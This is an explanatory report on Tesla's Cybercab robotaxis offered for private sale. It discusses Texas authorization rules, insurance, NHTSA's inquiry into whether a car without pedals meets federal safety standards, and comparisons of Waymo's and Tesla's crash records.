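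FOX 4's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026) lists the conditions a company must meet for authorization: a recording device, compliance with traffic law, a driving system that complies with federal law, and the ability to reach a "minimal risk condition" (usually a stop somewhere safe) if the system fails. A private owner does not have to satisfy the department on any of these.

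The exemption depends on how the owner uses the car. TxDMV's *Chapter 220* (2025) ties authorization to carrying passengers or goods for a commercial enterprise, so a Cybercab would need to be covered by an authorization as soon as its owner lent it to Tesla's ride service. The handout plainly exempts personal use, so Tesla's monthly fee for driving a private Cybercab is a weak argument that the car is already part of a commercial enterprise.

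Texas could regulate private cars more closely later. Until 2025, Texas law prohibited state agencies from regulating the operation of automated vehicles, and the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* shows that the new act removed that prohibition.

### Insurance for a car without a driver

Roamly, a specialist insurer that already covers other Teslas, announced a policy for the Cybercab on November 18, five days after Tesla sent out its invitations. Scott (2026), in *Roamly Targets Tesla (NASDAQ*, reports that the policy uses the car's own data connection, so the owner does not have to install a tracking device. People who already insure another vehicle with Roamly can add the Cybercab to that policy. Roamly plans to offer cover wherever Tesla sells the car, but there is no list price, and owners have to request a quote.

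The closest published guide to insurance prices comes from supervised driving. Lemonade charges Tesla drivers about 50% less per mile while FSD is engaged, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026). If a Cybercab owner got the same discount on an assumed premium of $2,000 a year, they would save $1,000 a year, or about 8 cents a mile over 12,000 miles.

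The actual saving could be smaller. Part of a premium pays for theft, hail and other damage unrelated to how the car drives. Lemonade's customers can also take over when FSD makes a mistake, which a Cybercab's occupants cannot do. Insurers have little experience with privately owned cars that lack controls and may charge extra for the uncertainty.

Tesla has sold its own insurance in Texas since 2021, with premiums that depend partly on how carefully the customer drives. That pricing would make no sense for a Cybercab, which its owner cannot drive. The reported sales terms do not include a Tesla policy, although Tesla can estimate the risk better than any other insurer and, as the manufacturer, would have to pay for many crashes caused by its software anyway. Including liability cover in the $299 subscription would spare owners and injured people an argument over who pays first.

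Waymo is taking a simpler approach to insurance abroad. Allianz Partners will provide both fleet insurance and product liability insurance for its services in London and Munich, PYMNTS reports. With one insurer for both, it matters much less to an injured person whether the operator or the product was at fault.

According to PYMNTS, 38 US states regulate liability insurance for driverless cars, with minimums ranging from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California. Florida requires at least $1 million for a driverless car working in a ride network, but that rule does not apply to a car in purely private use. The same Cybercab could therefore carry much less insurance when it takes its owner to work than when it takes a paying passenger. A large operator can pay claims above its policy limit out of its own money, which most private owners can't.

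### How Tesla certified a car without pedals

Most countries approve a new car model before the manufacturer can sell it. The United States instead relies on self-certification, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026) explains. The carmaker declares that a car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the federal regulator, NHTSA, can check afterwards. The carmaker must not certify a car if it has reason to know the certificate is false or misleading in an important way.

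Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets every standard that applies to it. NHTSA opened an inquiry on September 3, the day the car entered service. The opening document, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), covers an estimated 1,000 cars and focuses on whether Tesla treated some standards as inapplicable.

#### NHTSA's questions

On September 10, NHTSA followed up with 21 requests that Tesla had to answer under oath. *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026) requires Tesla to list every standard it applied and explain how it determined that the car complied, whether by physical tests, simulation or engineering analysis. Tesla must also hand over any evidence that the car does not comply, even from tests it considers invalid.

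NHTSA asks whether the car has several pieces of equipment that make little sense without a driver, including rearview mirrors, a display showing the selected gear, and a turn signal that switches itself off when the steering wheel turns back. The brakes may be the hardest to explain. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) quotes the rule that service brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control." The Cybercab's hidden joystick would not meet that requirement, because people operate it by hand.

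NHTSA also wants to know whether Tesla certified the car with temporary controls attached. If it did, Tesla has to explain how it could legally remove them, since federal law prohibits manufacturers from disabling equipment that a standard requires. If it did not, Tesla probably has to argue that the relevant standards do not apply.

Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, expects Tesla to make that second argument. Regulators wrote many of the standards for human drivers, and mirrors are useless in a car without a driver. But the brake standard has no obvious exception for software. NHTSA is also rewriting eight sets of rules, including those on brake pedals and mirrors, and this work would be less urgent if the old rules did not cover driverless cars. Tesla could reply that the new rules will only remove doubt, but NHTSA insists that the existing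 standards remain in force until the new rules are finished.

#### Tesla's answer

Tesla had until September 30 to reply. It asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until October 30. Tesla answered, but the public version is a single sentence marking the entire file as confidential business information. On November 16, after the invitations had gone out, Potter said the inquiry was still under way. NHTSA had not announced a finding.

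Invited customers therefore had to decide whether to pay a nonrefundable deposit without knowing why Tesla considers the car legal. InsideEVs reported that Tesla had also claimed confidentiality for its 2025 answers about how its robotaxis handle bad weather.

The penalty for an incomplete or untruthful answer is up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million. At the full daily rate, a single continuing violation would take almost 14 years to reach that maximum. The criminal penalties are more serious, because anyone who falsifies or withholds information can face up to 15 years in prison.

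### Four ways the inquiry could end

NHTSA could accept Tesla's certification. Private sales could then continue, and other manufacturers would probably use the same argument for their own cars.

Tesla could also seek an exemption, as Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox did. Zoox certified its own vehicle without manual controls in 2022, and NHTSA began an investigation. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) describes a standoff of about two years, after which Zoox agreed to apply for an exemption. Zoox received one in the summer of 2026, but the law limits the exemption to 2,500 vehicles a year.

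That limit would be a serious problem for Tesla because it is only about 2% of the number of Cybercabs its Texas factory is equipped to build. With so few cars, Tesla would have little reason to sell any to private customers instead of using them in its own service.

A third possibility is that NHTSA finishes its new rules before it decides about the old certification. This seems the most likely, because the Trump administration also wants to remove barriers to driverless cars. The new rules would help with cars built later, but a car normally has to meet the standards in force on the day it was built, so NHTSA would still have to decide what to do about the Cybercabs already on the road.

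Finally, NHTSA could find that the car breaks a standard, which would normally lead to a recall. Tesla could ask the agency to excuse the violation as inconsequential to safety. It would have a good case for a missing mirror. The brakes would be harder, because Tesla would have to show that the car stops just as reliably without a pedal.

#### What a recall would mean for an owner

In a recall, federal law requires the manufacturer to repair the car for free, replace it, or refund the purchase price minus reasonable depreciation. This gives private owners some protection that the reported sales terms do not. If Tesla could not make the car comply and chose a refund after one year, the owner might get about $24,000, assuming the car loses its value evenly over five years.

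Federal law does not require Tesla to include subscription fees in a refund, pay for taxis while the car waits for a repair or provide a temporary replacement. The manufacturer chooses among the remedies, so an owner who wants a refund may get a repair.

Tesla could send a software update to its own cars and its customers' cars at the same time, but a new brake control would require work on every car. Tesla could repair its fleet in batches and keep the rest in service, while a private owner with only one Cybercab would have to do without it during the repair.

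A recall does not automatically take a car off the road, and many people drive recalled cars for months before getting them repaired. But Tesla can stop a Cybercab by changing its service area, so owners might not be able to keep using theirs. In Texas, a finding against the car could also threaten Tesla's ride service, because the service's state authorization depends on compliance with federal law.

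Tesla also could not deliver new cars with an unrepaired violation. If NHTSA made its finding in early 2027, customers who had received a Cybercab in December would have to rely on the recall, while those still waiting would not yet have paid the full price.

### Waymo's crash record

A clear finding from NHTSA would establish whether the Cybercab complies with federal equipment standards. Crash rates are better evidence of how well the car drives, because those standards do not test whether its software can avoid a cyclist.

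Waymo has the strongest safety record in the industry. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) compares the crash rates of its driverless cars with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The study took Waymo's crashes from the company's federal reports and human drivers' crashes from police records. It adjusted the human crash rates for unreported crashes and for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

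Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Such crashes are rare, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 39% to 99%. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with a narrower interval of 87% to 99%.

Most of the study's authors worked for Waymo, but it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and a separate comparison that the insurer Swiss Re helped produce also favors Waymo. That comparison, by Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), counted liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, while human drivers would have caused about 78 and 26 over the same distance. Liability claims are a useful check because they cover crashes for which somebody thought Waymo should pay, so they largely exclude those in which another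 driver hit a stationary Waymo.

Both studies date from before Waymo opened freeway trips to the public, and the crash study compares driving only on ordinary streets, so they give little evidence about the danger to construction crews that led to California's ban. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven almost five times as far as the crash study covered, with newer software and in more cities, so its current crash rate could be higher or lower.

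### Tesla's crash record

Tesla's robotaxi record is much shorter. NHTSA requires companies to report many crashes involving automated driving, including minor ones. By mid-January 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes in its Austin service over roughly 800,000 miles, or about one every 57,000 miles, according to Electrek's count and mileage estimate.

An employee was on board to intervene for nearly all those miles and may have prevented some crashes, so the figure does not measure driverless performance. The software has also changed since then. The count includes crashes that were another driver's fault. Police records omit many minor crashes, such as scrapes in a car park, because people never report them, so a comparison with those records makes Tesla look worse than it is.

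Tesla initially withheld its descriptions of these crashes from the public, which made it hard to tell who hit whom. In March 2026 it asked NHTSA to keep parts of its data on eight incidents confidential (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026), though the letter does not identify them as robotaxi crashes.

A Cybercab lost its whole driver-side door panel in a crash in Philadelphia in October, according to *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash* (Lambert, 2026). It is unknown who was at fault, and outsiders can learn little from a photograph alone. Tesla had no permit to run robotaxis in the city, so the crash should not count against the mileage of its ride service.

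Scott reports that Tesla advertises FSD as about seven times safer than human drivers, based on more than 15 billion miles. Owners supervised almost all of that driving, so the figure reflects the safety of the software with a person supervising it, while a Cybercab has only the software.

#### How many miles are enough?

Tesla's cars had driven almost two million miles without supervision by the end of September 2026. Even a perfect record over that distance would prove little about serious crashes. About 1.2 people die in traffic for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so two million miles of average driving would lead to about 0.02 deaths.

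If a car drives N miles without a certain kind of crash, statisticians can be about 95% confident that its true rate of such crashes is below 3 ÷ N per mile. For two million miles, that upper limit is one crash every 667,000 miles. A car that seriously injured someone that often would be far more dangerous than a typical human driver, but it would still have about a 5% chance of having had no such crashes so far.

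More driving will solve this part of the problem. At October's pace of 558,000 miles a week, Tesla would drive as many miles as the Waymo crash study covered in just under two years, or sooner if its service keeps growing.

#### Data for a fair comparison

Distance alone would not make the two companies' crash records comparable. Waymo's published rates cover driverless cars on ordinary streets in four cities, while Tesla's early crash count comes from supervised cars in Austin. Even with the same software, a car that drives mainly at night in a busy city center will have different crashes from one that drives by day in quiet suburbs.

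To apply the same human benchmark to Tesla and Waymo, researchers would need Tesla to publish its unsupervised miles by month, city and type of road. Each crash report would have to state whether an employee was supervising. Researchers would also need the crash's location, the severity of any injury and a description of what each vehicle did. They could then separate out crashes in which someone else hit a parked robotaxi.

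Austin and Dallas would be the best places to start, because both companies carry passengers there. Private Cybercabs should have their own mileage total, since they will use home garages and driveways that robotaxis rarely enter. Otherwise, the miles driven by a safe company fleet could hide a problem that mainly affects private owners.
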